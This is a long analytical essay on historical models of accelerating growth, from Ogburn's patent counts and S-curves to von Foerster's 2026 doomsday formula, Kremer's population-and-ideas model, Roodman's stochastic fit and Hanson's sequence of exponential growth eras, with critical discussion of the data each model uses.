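Ogburn wanted a yearly count of inventions, but no complete one existed. He warned that any list he compiled would exaggerate the growth, because recent records are fuller. The United States Patent Office had counted the patents it granted since 1838, which made its figures "valuable, though fragmentary, evidence". He printed the number for every fifth year from 1840 to 1920. The growth rates and doubling times below follow from his figures.

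| Period | Patents granted in the first and last year | Average growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 to 1860 | 473 and 4,819 | 12.3% | 6 years |
| 1860 to 1880 | 4,819 and 13,947 | 5.5% | 13 years |
| 1880 to 1900 | 13,947 and 26,499 | 3.3% | 22 years |
| 1900 to 1920 | 26,499 and 39,882 | 2.1% | 34 years |

The number of patents the Patent Office granted each year rose more between 1900 and 1920 than in any of the earlier periods, but the percentage growth rate had fallen by about five-sixths since the first period. Ogburn concluded that a steep straight line fits the figures better than an upward curve, which is evidence against the idea that inventions grow like compound interest.

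A count of yearly patents measures additions to the stock of inventions, but the comparison still fails. Under compound interest, the stock and the yearly additions grow at the same percentage rate. If the additions instead rise in a straight line from almost nothing, the stock grows with the square of time, and its growth rate falls from about 10% a year after 20 years to 2.5% after 80.

The steady lengthening of the doubling time is partly due to the choice of years. The number of grants reached 44,934 in 1915, then fell by 11% over the next five years, which included most of the First World War. From 1900 to 1915 the doubling time was about 20 years, slightly shorter than in the previous period. The safer conclusion is that the number doubled about every six years until 1870 and roughly every thirty years afterwards.

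Congress had reorganised the patent system in 1836, so some of the fast early growth probably came from inventors learning to use a new office. The population was also growing. Dividing Ogburn's figures by the census population gives about 28 patents per million people in 1840, 153 in 1860, 278 in 1880, 348 in 1900 and 376 in 1920. Between 1900 and 1920 patents per person rose by only 8%, and most of the increase in the total came from population growth. If a larger stock of inventions makes further invention easier, we would expect each person to produce more inventions. By 1920 this effect was either small or offset by something else.

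Patent counts can't settle the matter because, as Ogburn had already pointed out, they don't measure how important each patent is. The real growth rate fell by less than the table suggests if the average patent was more important in 1920 than in 1860, and by more if it was less important.

### What Ogburn expected next

Ogburn warned that even a formula that fitted all the facts of cultural growth would describe only past experience, and that extrapolating it might prove inaccurate. But in the next sentence he said that, if the past is a guide, people should expect "a greatly increasing cultural growth and much more rapid social changes". He based this on the whole record since the stone age rather than on eighty years of patents, and illustrated it by quoting Lowie on the hundred-year-old pupil.

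The two forecasts are partly compatible, because the number of inventions a year can keep rising while its percentage growth rate falls. People who have to adapt may care more about the number, and Ogburn was thinking of them when he complained that as soon as people adjust to one change, another arrives. But if "greatly increasing" means a constant or rising growth rate, the only statistics he had suggested a falling one.

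He also considers what might slow growth down: people might run out of wants, natural resources might run short, or society might be unable to absorb so much new culture. He doubts that wants will run out, because a writer two thousand years earlier could also have observed that people already had houses, clothes and transport. On absorption, he asks whether education will come to take forty or fifty years of a person's life, or whether each person will learn an ever narrower speciality. He thinks specialisation would let society as a whole absorb more, but he doesn't take the question further. The time needed for learning is a serious problem for his mechanism, because a stock of knowledge can't help inventors who have no time to learn it.

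### S-curves for single inventions

In 1916 R. A. Lehfeldt had found that British trade, the German birth rate and the British population followed an S-curve, changing slowly, then rapidly, then slowly again. Ogburn objected that such figures measure how far the effects of an invention have spread, not how many inventions there are. The German birth rate, for example, may have fallen largely because knowledge of new birth control methods was spreading. The spread of each invention could follow an S-curve even if a society produced inventions at a constant rate.

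The sociologist F. Stuart Chapin found the same S-curve when he counted improvements to a single invention, the sulky plough, which has wheels and a seat for the driver. Allport and Hartman describe and then criticise his results in *The Prediction of Cultural Change* (1931). Chapin used the economist Simon Kuznets's figures on patents connected with the plough. The number of patents in each four-year period rose until 1884 and then declined to a minimum in 1923. The S-curve is the running total of the 549 patents, year by year.

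Chapin's explanation is that a basic invention attracts many people who try to improve it, and each success gives others something to build on. But the better the plough does its particular job, the fewer useful improvements remain, and inventors turn to other things.

Chapin also studied political inventions. Galveston, Texas, adopted government by a small elected commission at the start of the century, and other cities copied it, with the most adoptions in 1913. The number of cities with the plan also followed an S-curve. Chapin recognised that he was now counting copies of one invention, whereas with the plough he had counted improvements.

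If improvement in every invention eventually levels off, technology as a whole can keep growing only if new inventions keep appearing. Ogburn's patent total covers both young inventions and exhausted ones, so its growth depends on how many new inventions appear and how much each can be improved.

### Hart's rising envelope

Hornell Hart, a sociologist who spent much of his career at Duke University, combined the S-curves into a general law of acceleration. He set out his views in *The Technique of Social Progress* (1931), a 1946 paper on technological acceleration and the atomic bomb, and later work on acceleration in social change. He looked at what people could do with inventions, including how fast they could travel and how far their weapons could reach, instead of counting the inventions themselves.

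In Hart's account, each technology improves along a roughly logistic S-curve, so it eventually nears a ceiling. Another technology with a higher ceiling then takes over. Horses can't be bred to run at 100 kilometres an hour, but trains can exceed that speed, and aircraft can go faster than any train. The envelope, a line drawn across the tops of the successive S-curves, can keep rising even though each technology levels off. Hart believed that the envelope rose faster and faster over the long run, and he treated the atomic bomb as part of that trend rather than as an isolated surprise.

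This is an attractive way to reconcile ceilings with continued growth, but we can't infer the shape of the envelope from S-curves alone. The shape depends on how much higher each ceiling is than the last and how long the next surge takes to arrive. The table gives three invented cases that start from a ceiling of 100.

| Each new ceiling | Time between surges | Shape of the envelope |
|---|---|---|
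| 100 higher than the last | Always 50 years | Linear |
| Four times the last | Always 50 years | Exponential, doubling every 25 years |
| Four times the last | 50 years, then 40, then 32, each wait 80% of the one before | Faster than exponential, with no limit as year 250 approaches |

All three consist entirely of logistic surges. To establish a law of acceleration, Hart needed evidence about the steps from one surge to the next, and there are far fewer steps than points on the curves. A history of travel may have hundreds of recorded speeds but only five or six major changes of technology. Fitting each surge very precisely does little to make up for having so few steps.

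Hart's measures are good evidence of the best humanity has achieved, but much weaker evidence of how fast ordinary life has changed. Only a few people in the fastest vehicle reach the top speed of each period, so it can rise for decades while most people travel as they did before. Records also can't fall, even when people stop using the machines that set them.

### Can a fitted curve predict invention?

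Allport, a psychologist at Syracuse University, and his colleague Hartman were criticizing Chapin and Alfred Kroeber, an anthropologist and former student of Boas who had looked for regular cycles in the dimensions of women's clothes. They weren't writing about Hart, but several of their objections apply to anyone who uses growth curves to predict inventions.

Allport and Hartman first object to adding unlike things together. In his study of Detroit's government, Chapin counted rubbish collection, the zoo and band concerts as one unit each. He admitted this was questionable, but argued that with enough items the errors would cancel out. Allport and Hartman reply that even if some apples are large and some pears are small, counting them together is still not measurement. They say the fruit must have a measurable property in common, such as weight. For ploughs, they suggest the cost of ploughing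 an acre, which would show how well the machine served its users regardless of the number of patents.

The objection is serious for Ogburn, who had himself noted how unequal inventions are. It weakens Hart's argument less, because he measures one purpose at a time, using quantities such as speed and range that have ordinary physical units. A kilometre per hour means the same for a horse as for an aeroplane. But Hart must still show that a few such purposes represent technology in general.

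Their second objection is that nobody can calculate an invention's ceiling in advance. Chapin compared inventions to organisms, and growth curves had worked well for organisms. The biologist Raymond Pearl had fitted them to the weight of a rat, to yeast cells and to fruit flies in a bottle, as well as to national populations. But an animal is born with nearly all its organs and then enlarges them, whereas inventors add parts to a machine for reasons that may not have existed when it first appeared. The first cars only had to move, but later buyers wanted safety, economy, comfort, good looks and status, and each of these opened a new field for improvement. Allport and Hartman agree that the purposes a car can serve will eventually run out and that the curve will then flatten. But they deny that anyone can know beforehand how many purposes there will be, which is the number needed to calculate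 the ceiling.

They also argue that nobody can predict the content of an invention, because fully describing it would amount to inventing it. Someone in 1880 might have predicted that people would fly by 1930, but could not have described the aeroplanes. This is right, but it doesn't rule out every forecast. An insurer can predict how many policyholders will die next year without knowing which ones, and Allport and Hartman acknowledge that Chapin suggested predicting only the number of improvements. But the insurer's method works because the conditions that cause deaths change little from year to year, whereas the conditions that produce inventions do change, partly because of earlier inventions.

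In *Theories of Socioeconomic Growth*, the economist Joseph Spengler (1949) thought the logistic curve was probably the best available growth formula, since it often fitted population growth and the spread of culture. But he said it holds only while no important new influence on growth appears. When one does, the forecaster needs a new formula that fits both the old facts and the new. A formula that closely fits the growth of one thing also may not fit the growth of others. And because a logistic curve only approaches its ceiling, it can't represent a society that declines.

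In Hart's scheme, a new influence of this kind arrives at the start of every surge. For example, the jet engine made any ceiling calculated from propeller aircraft obsolete. A logistic curve fitted to the old technology therefore can't predict the next one. The forecast of continued acceleration rests on the expectation, based on past experience, that new technologies will keep arriving on schedule.

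The record for human speed shows how that expectation can fail. Within two centuries the fastest travellers had gone from horses to trains, aircraft and rockets, and in 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour on their way back from the Moon. Nobody travelled any faster in the next fifty years, although extending the envelope from 1969 would have predicted much higher speeds within a decade or two.

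## Growth that would reach infinity on a fixed date

Ogburn mentioned population growth as one reason inventions might multiply, but he treated it as an outside influence. The case for acceleration is much stronger if population and technology reinforce each other, so that more people have more ideas and better techniques support more people. Growth is then hyperbolic, and its formula reaches infinity on a date that anyone can calculate in advance.

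In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated that world population would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Their formula tracked world population for more than thirty years before it failed, and economists have since built a theory around it.

### Where the date comes from

Suppose that a population *N* has a growth rate of *aN*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are positive constants. The number of people added per year is the rate times the population:

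d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^(1+*b*).

The exponent *b* measures how strongly the growth rate responds to population size. Doubling the population doubles its growth rate if *b* is 1 and raises it by 41% if *b* is 0.5. If *b* is zero, the growth is exponential.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by *N*^(1+*b*) and integrate from a starting population *N*₀ at time zero:

1/*N*₀^*b* − 1/*N*^*b* = *abt*.

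The right side rises steadily with time. The left side can't rise above 1/*N*₀^*b*, because 1/*N*^*b* shrinks towards zero as the population grows but never becomes negative. The two sides can therefore stay equal only until

*t*\* = 1/(*abN*₀^*b*),

and as that time approaches, *N* grows without limit. Since *aN*₀^*b* is the growth rate at the start, the time left is simply 1 divided by *b* times the current growth rate. A population growing at 2% a year has 50 years left if *b* is 1, and 100 years if *b* is 0.5. Weak feedback delays the date, but any positive *b* produces one.

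### The doomsday paper

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science* in November 1960. Biologists usually expected animal populations to follow a logistic curve, because crowded animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. In game-theory terms, people stop playing against one another and play together against nature, and a larger coalition may play better.

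This is a thin argument, and it doesn't give a value for *b*. They let the data decide. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, dropped any that they suspected of merely repeating another, and fitted the curve by least squares. With *t* as the year, the result was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent 0.99 is 1/*b*, so *b* is almost exactly 1. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so naming the day was a joke. But 0.87 of a year does fall on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

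Under this formula the doubling time is always about half the time left. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death." Yet even one day before that date, when the formula gives a population of 62 trillion, each person would still have about two square metres of land.

They also applied the formula to the past. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They acknowledged this, saying that the assumption about communication would lose its meaning that far back.

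Readers have never agreed on how serious the paper was. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in print that he was joking. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, which draws on von Foerster's archive, the historian Alan MacEachern finds the published wording, in which people are "squeezed" to death, clearer and funnier than an earlier version in which they choke. But the paper contains a real proposal, a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would keep the population constant by cutting the average family to just above two children.

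### The replies, and how the formula did

The following March, *Science* printed the first replies under the title *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), together with a defence by von Foerster and his co-authors. Critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (MacEachern, SciTechDaily, 2026).

Demographers correctly objected that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but the formula doesn't require doublings that fast until May 2025, when it predicts 120 billion people. The objection shows that the formula must eventually fail, but gives no reason to distrust it for 1970 or 1990. Harold Dorn expected it to fail soon. He wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as quoted in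 The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

Dorn turned out to be wrong. The table compares the formula with UN population figures and approximate growth rates. For 1960 and 1980, the actual growth rate is the average over the following decade.

| Date | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
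| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 1% |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 | Infinite | 0.8% |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula gave. The Nautilus article *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports the economist Javier Birchenall's observation that in the 1960s and 1970s the formula did better than conventional projections, which kept coming out too low. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to the date. The formula's figure overtook the actual population at about that time.

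This record makes the formula look more accurate than it was. Its distinctive prediction was that the growth rate would keep rising, but the actual rate had stopped rising by 1970 and was below the formula's rate from the mid-1970s. The totals stayed close for another twenty years only because the actual population had risen above the formula's figure in the 1960s, and the formula took time to catch up.

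### The demographic transition

Death rates fell first, as better medicine, sanitation and food supply let far more children survive. Parents went on having large families for a generation or more, and the gap between births and deaths produced the record growth of the 1960s. Then birth rates fell too, from an average of about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition.

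Economists have several explanations for why richer parents have fewer children. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, especially when women's wages rise relative to men's. Richer parents also spend longer educating each child and rely less on their children for support in old age. Contraception and city life also reduced family size, even in countries that were still fairly poor.

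Von Foerster and his co-authors asked for the birth rate to be cut by about half, and it has since fallen by slightly more than that. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion, but most of the fall came from parents choosing to have fewer children.

The forecast failed because people stopped turning each gain in productivity into population growth. Technology kept up with population, as the paper assumed it would, and the world didn't run out of food. The failure therefore doesn't support Malthus, who thought famine, disease or war would check any growing population.

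Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the conditions of his own time for permanent ones. He says an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the beginning of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The 1960 paper claims, on the contrary, that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Even if we accept those figures, Elizabeth could have expected an infinite population as early as 1917. All three rulers also lived during the two thousand years that von Foerster and his coauthors used to fit the curve.

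### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The 1960 paper presents a curve but hardly any economics to explain it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a two-part mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Technology determines how many people can live. Output is *Ap*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is population and *α* is less than 1, because more workers on the same land each produce less. Income per person is therefore *A*/*p*^(1−*α*). Kremer assumes that population rises when income is above some fixed level *y* and falls when it is below, so it settles at

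*p* = (*A*/*y*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

When *α* is two-thirds, doubling technology supports eight times as many people at the same income, and population's percentage growth rate is three times that of technology. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) supports this part of the model. Ashraf and Galor compared countries before the industrial era and found that better technology and better land went with denser populations, but not with noticeably higher incomes.

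People, in turn, determine how fast technology improves. A plough design costs the same to invent whether a hundred farmers use it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and everyone can use them all. Kremer therefore sets the growth rate of technology at *gp*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together gives

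growth rate of population = *gp*/(1 − *α*),

which is the equation for hyperbolic growth with *b* equal to 1.

The relevant population in Kremer's model is everyone whose ideas can eventually spread, which for most of recent history means nearly everyone. The model therefore doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but could use ideas from the whole world. He also accepts that research productivity may be low in poor, crowded countries.

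### The regression

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990, which he divided into 37 periods. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, a regression of the growth rate on population should have a slope of zero. He found that each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Using only the data after 200 BC made almost no difference.

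This is nearly the same as the doomsday curve. If population grew along Kremer's slope from its 1990 level of 5.3 billion, it would become infinite in about 2026. Kremer did not predict this, and he supposed that von Foerster's group had made their prediction as a joke. At today's population, his line would give growth of 4.3% a year, about five times the actual rate.

The regression is weaker than the 92% figure suggests. Every period before 1800 has fewer than a billion people and growth below 0.6%, so those points cluster together and the twentieth-century data largely determine the fitted line. When Kremer kept only 11 evenly spaced observations, the slope doubled to 1.11. The figures before 200 BC also rest on archaeology and anthropology rather than censuses.

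Kremer has a fair answer to part of this, which is that random errors should hide the relationship between population size and growth. If someone underestimates the population in one period, growth into the next looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. He adds that the compilers of most of his data believed in sudden rises followed by plateaus, so they had no reason to make their estimates follow a hyperbola. There is a separate dispute over whether the ancient figures fit a smooth curve better than a few jumps.

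### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that were separated by rising seas when the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC. The Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island were cut off from the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa. Kremer assumes that people everywhere had similar technology then, so the regions with more land would have had more people. If more people produce more ideas, technology should then have advanced faster in the larger regions.

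Population densities in about 1500 broadly fit Kremer's model, in which density indicates technology. The Old World had nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Their technologies followed a similar order. The Old World had iron, writing and ocean-going ships, the Americas had farming and cities, and Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had a simpler toolkit than mainland Australians, but estimates of their population density are so uncertain that it may have been higher than the mainland's. The population of Flinders Island died out.

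This is better evidence that population affects technology than the regression is, because the regions couldn't copy one another and the differences between them are enormous. But there are only five regions. Eurasia also had more plants and large animals suited to domestication than the others, partly because it is so big, and that could have put it ahead even if the number of inventors made no difference.

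The comparison also doesn't establish that growth speeds up as a population grows. In Kolodny and colleagues' simulation, a larger population keeps more tools because it invents more and forgets less, but the number of tools then settles at a steady level. This model would produce the same ranking. It would also explain Tasmania and Flinders Island, where small groups may have lost skills, more directly than a model in which technology only improves.

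### Does the loop need people?

Ogburn's loop ran from inventions to further inventions, with population outside it. Kremer's general version makes it possible to compare the two ideas. He uses an equation based on one by the economist Charles Jones, in which the yearly improvement in technology is *gp*^*ψ*·*A*^*φ*. Here *ψ* measures how research output responds to the number of people, and *φ* measures how far existing technology helps with the next improvement. Both are 1 in the simple model. In general, the exponent in the population equation is

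*b* = *ψ* − (1 − *φ*)(1 − *α*).

If people contribute nothing and technology builds only on itself, then *ψ* is zero, and matching the population record (*b* = 1, with *α* at two-thirds) requires a *φ* of 4. Each doubling of technology would then make technology grow eight times as fast. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such speedup. Technology building only on itself therefore can't explain both the long rise in population growth and the steadiness of the last century, unless inventions recently became much less useful for making further ones, which Kremer considers unlikely.

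In the equation, population still reaches infinity if the loop is somewhat weaker. If every invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, *φ* is zero and *b* falls from 1 to two-thirds. Reaching infinity then takes 50% longer from the same starting growth rate.

Kremer avoids infinity by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. Above a certain income, people have fewer children, which ends the acceleration in population growth. Population then lags further behind technology, and income rises faster still.

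Kremer's account is elegant, but it did not predict the demographic transition. He wrote about 25 years after population growth had peaked, and he took the effect of income on births from studies of what had already happened.

### Roodman's random shocks

Population growth can peak without output growth doing the same, so a defender might say that von Foerster should have measured output instead. Roodman used world output since 10,000 BCE and also tried to solve a statistical problem. A fitted curve treats wars, plagues and lucky decades as errors around a fixed path, but a plague shrinks the economy, and if growth depends on the economy's size, later growth is slower too.

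His model therefore includes chance. At each moment, output changes by an amount that depends on its current size, following an equation like the one for hyperbolic growth, plus a random shock. The next change starts from the resulting level of output. After fitting the model to history, Roodman used it to generate many possible futures from the output of 2019. Output reached infinity in nearly all of them, with a median date of 2047.

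Most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which may be too close a fit. If each observation is compared with a forecast made from the one before, only a fifth of them should fall in that band. Either the model allows for larger shocks than usually occur, or the people who estimated ancient output smoothed their figures.

The model fits the last two centuries worst. Growth surged more in the nineteenth century than the model would usually produce (a surge that large had about a 10% chance), and in recent decades it has been oddly stable. This stability doesn't affect the forecast, which depends only on current output. An economy that has grown at 3% for decades gets the same forecast as one of the same size whose growth is rising every year. In the model, the recent slowdown is due to chance, and growth later returns to the old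 curve. The 2047 date therefore assumes that nothing fundamental changed in the twentieth century, and the demographic transition is a strong reason to think that something did.

Roodman doesn't believe the forecast either. He calls the near-certainty of an explosion implausible and suggests that a model with several variables might handle the last two centuries better. He concludes from the good fit that the human system is unstable, which is compatible with growth or collapse. His possible futures include an implosion in which people cross environmental thresholds.

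### What the failed date refutes

The essayist Scott Alexander (2019) gives the most popular defence of the theory in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He accepts that the loop between people and technology was real. When population growth slowed in the 1960s, better technology no longer led to ever faster population growth, and growth stopped heading towards infinity. The Industrial Revolution had partly substituted for population growth, because machines could turn wealth into more production without more births, but machines couldn't do research.

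The events of the last sixty years rule out the 1960 formula, in which a population's growth rate depends only on its size. The formula closely fit two thousand years of population history, but it failed when people began to respond differently to prosperity. Its failure doesn't refute the claim that larger populations produce more ideas, because the forecast could have failed even if that claim is true.

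The slowdown in births explains only part of the simple theory's failure. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. World population has nearly tripled since 1960, so technology should now be improving nearly three times as fast as it was then, even though births have slowed, but it isn't. The link from people to ideas must therefore be weaker than in the model, probably because each further percentage improvement takes more work as technology advances.

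Population growth alone may not have been enough to bring about modern economic growth. In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Charles Jones (1999) simulated economic history with the same loop between people and ideas. He concluded that the most important factor in the move to modern growth was arguably a rise in the share of output that went to inventors.

Kremer's general model can accommodate a weaker link. When *φ* is below 1, the steady growth rate of technology depends on the population's growth rate rather than on its size, as in the simple model. With the values Kremer considers reasonable, 1% population growth sustains 2% technological growth, and zero population growth eventually sustains none. The UN expects world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. The feedback that once implied infinity in 2026 now implies a long slowdown, unless more of the population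 goes into research or, as Alexander suggests, AI replaces the missing researchers.

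## A few growth eras separated by jumps

In the formulas of von Foerster, Kremer and Roodman, growth gets a little faster with every increase in size. But growth may instead have been roughly steady for long periods, with jumps between them. The University of Illinois economist Folke Dovring allowed for this in *The Principle of Acceleration* (1969), which counts history as accelerating as long as each period's average growth rate is higher than the previous period's. Within a period, progress may be steady, slow down after an early spurt, or even reverse for a while.

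Dovring warned that the choice of periods affects the result. Suppose growth in six successive centuries averages 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.2% a year. A historian who divides the record in half gets 0.2% for both periods and finds no acceleration, but one who divides it after the first century gets 0.1% followed by 0.22% and finds that growth has more than doubled.

His modern examples of acceleration don't meet his definition. He notes that additions to population, income and wealth get larger every decade, and that more trained scientists are alive now than lived in all previous generations. Both would also be true under steady exponential growth. If the number of people qualifying as scientists doubles every 15 years, and each lives for another 40, then at any time 84% of all the scientists who have ever qualified are still alive.

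### Hanson's three eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) turned the idea of eras into a model, which he revised until 2000. He used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, expressed as the number of people that output could support at subsistence. Most came from DeLong, who had derived them from population figures. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

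In the simplest version of the model, world output *Y* is a sum of exponential terms:

*Y* = *A*₁·2^(*t*/*D*₁) + *A*₂·2^(*t*/*D*₂) + …

Each term represents a way of making a living, such as foraging, and grows with its own constant doubling time *D*. A term with a short doubling time may start out tiny, but it eventually overtakes the slower ones, and total growth speeds up to match its rate. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output.

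Four terms gave an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no familiar era, and Hanson labelled it with question marks. It seems to be there only because industrial growth arrived more gradually than a simple sum allows. He therefore tried a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

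*Y* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*),

where *x* is the old term and *y* the new one. When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. When *a* is large, *Y* is close to whichever term is bigger, so the change of pace is sudden. When *a* is small, the change is gradual. With this formula three terms were enough, and the average error was 1.7%.

| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, CES | Dominant from |
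|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The value of *a* determines how long each transition takes. In the CES version, the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the old rate and the new one. Hanson's values of *a*, 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, imply that the weight on the new rate took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90% when farming replaced foraging, and about 430 years in the industrial transition. Relative to the doubling time of the previous era, the farming transition was much more sudden, since 2,400 years is about a hundredth of a foraging-era doubling, while 430 years is almost half of a farming-era one. Hanson suggests that farmers competed with foragers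 for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farm technology.

### Extrapolating to a fourth era

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson rounds the doubling times to 250,000, 900 and 15 years. The two jumps are then

250,000 / 900 ≈ 280 and 900 / 15 = 60.

If the next jump is as large as the first, the doubling time will fall from 15 years to 15/280 of a year, or about three weeks. If it is as large as the second, the doubling time will fall to 15/60 of a year, or three months. Hanson's article gives a range of a week to a month, which fits a current doubling time of about six years, as in the CES version, better than one of 15 years.

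Hanson estimates the date of the next jump by counting doublings. Output doubled about nine times in the foraging era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era. If eras last for similar numbers of doublings, the next jump should already have happened, and it hasn't. To get a date in the future, Hanson adds the evolution of animals, whose maximum brain size doubled about 16 times before humans appeared. If the industrial era also lasts for 16 doublings, it would end by around 2075. But brain size isn't economic output, as Hanson acknowledges.

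Hanson makes his forecast conditional on faster growth being possible and on the next jump resembling earlier ones. According to the abstract of the paper's final version, the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new era within a century. The IEEE Spectrum article opens with Hanson saying he expects a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called this a bit too bold and quoted his draft, where he had written that one "may" come.

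Hanson also doesn't expect the jumps to go on forever. Ten doublings of three months each would take two and a half years, and after another 60-fold jump the next ten would take about two weeks. If such jumps never stopped, output would reach infinity by a fixed date. He thinks growth would run into physical limits first, probably within a few decades of the next jump.

### Two jumps are very few

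The range from three weeks to three months comes from two past cases and is not a margin of error, so a third case could easily fall outside it.

Even the number of past jumps depends on which model is fitted. In the four-term sum, growth speeds up about 15-fold between farming and the unnamed era, then about fourfold when industry takes over. If the next jump is like one of these, the new doubling time will be one year or four years. The CES version gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement from June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. Forecasts based on the same history therefore range from about nine days to four years.

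Hanson tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth, because it dated the industrial transition to 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the new doubling time hardly changed, so Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than timing. But the industrial transition was well under way by 1900, which made it much easier to project than a transition that had not yet started.

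The CES version has also done poorly since Hanson published it. Its midpoint is 2020, so growth should still be rising towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, and output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. According to Roodman, output only doubled. Hanson's data include an allowance for new kinds of goods, but a similar allowance would raise Roodman's figure only to about 2.3.

### What the ancient figures are worth

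Hanson's argument requires steady growth in the foraging era, which he supports with three population figures. Growth from 10,000 people in 2 million BC to half a million in 750,000 BC implies one doubling every 220,000 years, and growth from there to 4 million in 10,000 BC implies a similar rate of one every 250,000 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, found an apparent mistake in the middle figure. It comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, who assumed an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper was wrong.

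If 9.65 million is the right figure, population doubled every 126,000 years until 750,000 BC and then fell by more than half. If Weiss got the density wrong instead, half a million could still be about right. The earliest figure is also doubtful, because it comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population that modern people descend from, and many more people may have been alive.

Kremer and Roodman use older guesses by the ecologist Edward Deevey: 125,000 people in 1 million BC, 1 million in 300,000 BC and 3.34 million in 25,000 BC. With these, the population's doubling time falls from 233,000 years to 158,000, and then to 58,000 in the period up to 10,000 BC. Growth looks steady with Hanson's figures and accelerating with Deevey's, but neither set is good enough to show which is right. Roodman keeps Deevey's because he doesn't think anyone has clearly improved on them.

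There are more estimates of world population for dates after 10,000 BC, but they aren't independent. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, largely because researchers copied and adjusted one another's work. One historical database gives an uncertainty of 100% either way for 10,000 BC, 75% for AD 1 and 25% for 1700. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

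Ancient output is harder still to estimate. DeLong found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, population grew faster when income per person was higher. He used this relationship to infer ancient incomes from ancient population growth. His method gives a substantial rise in income between AD 1 and 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall. DeLong also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied goods. This adjustment adds two doublings to the industrial era and none to the farming era, which makes the jump between them look bigger. Roodman points out that goods had been improving before 1800 as well.

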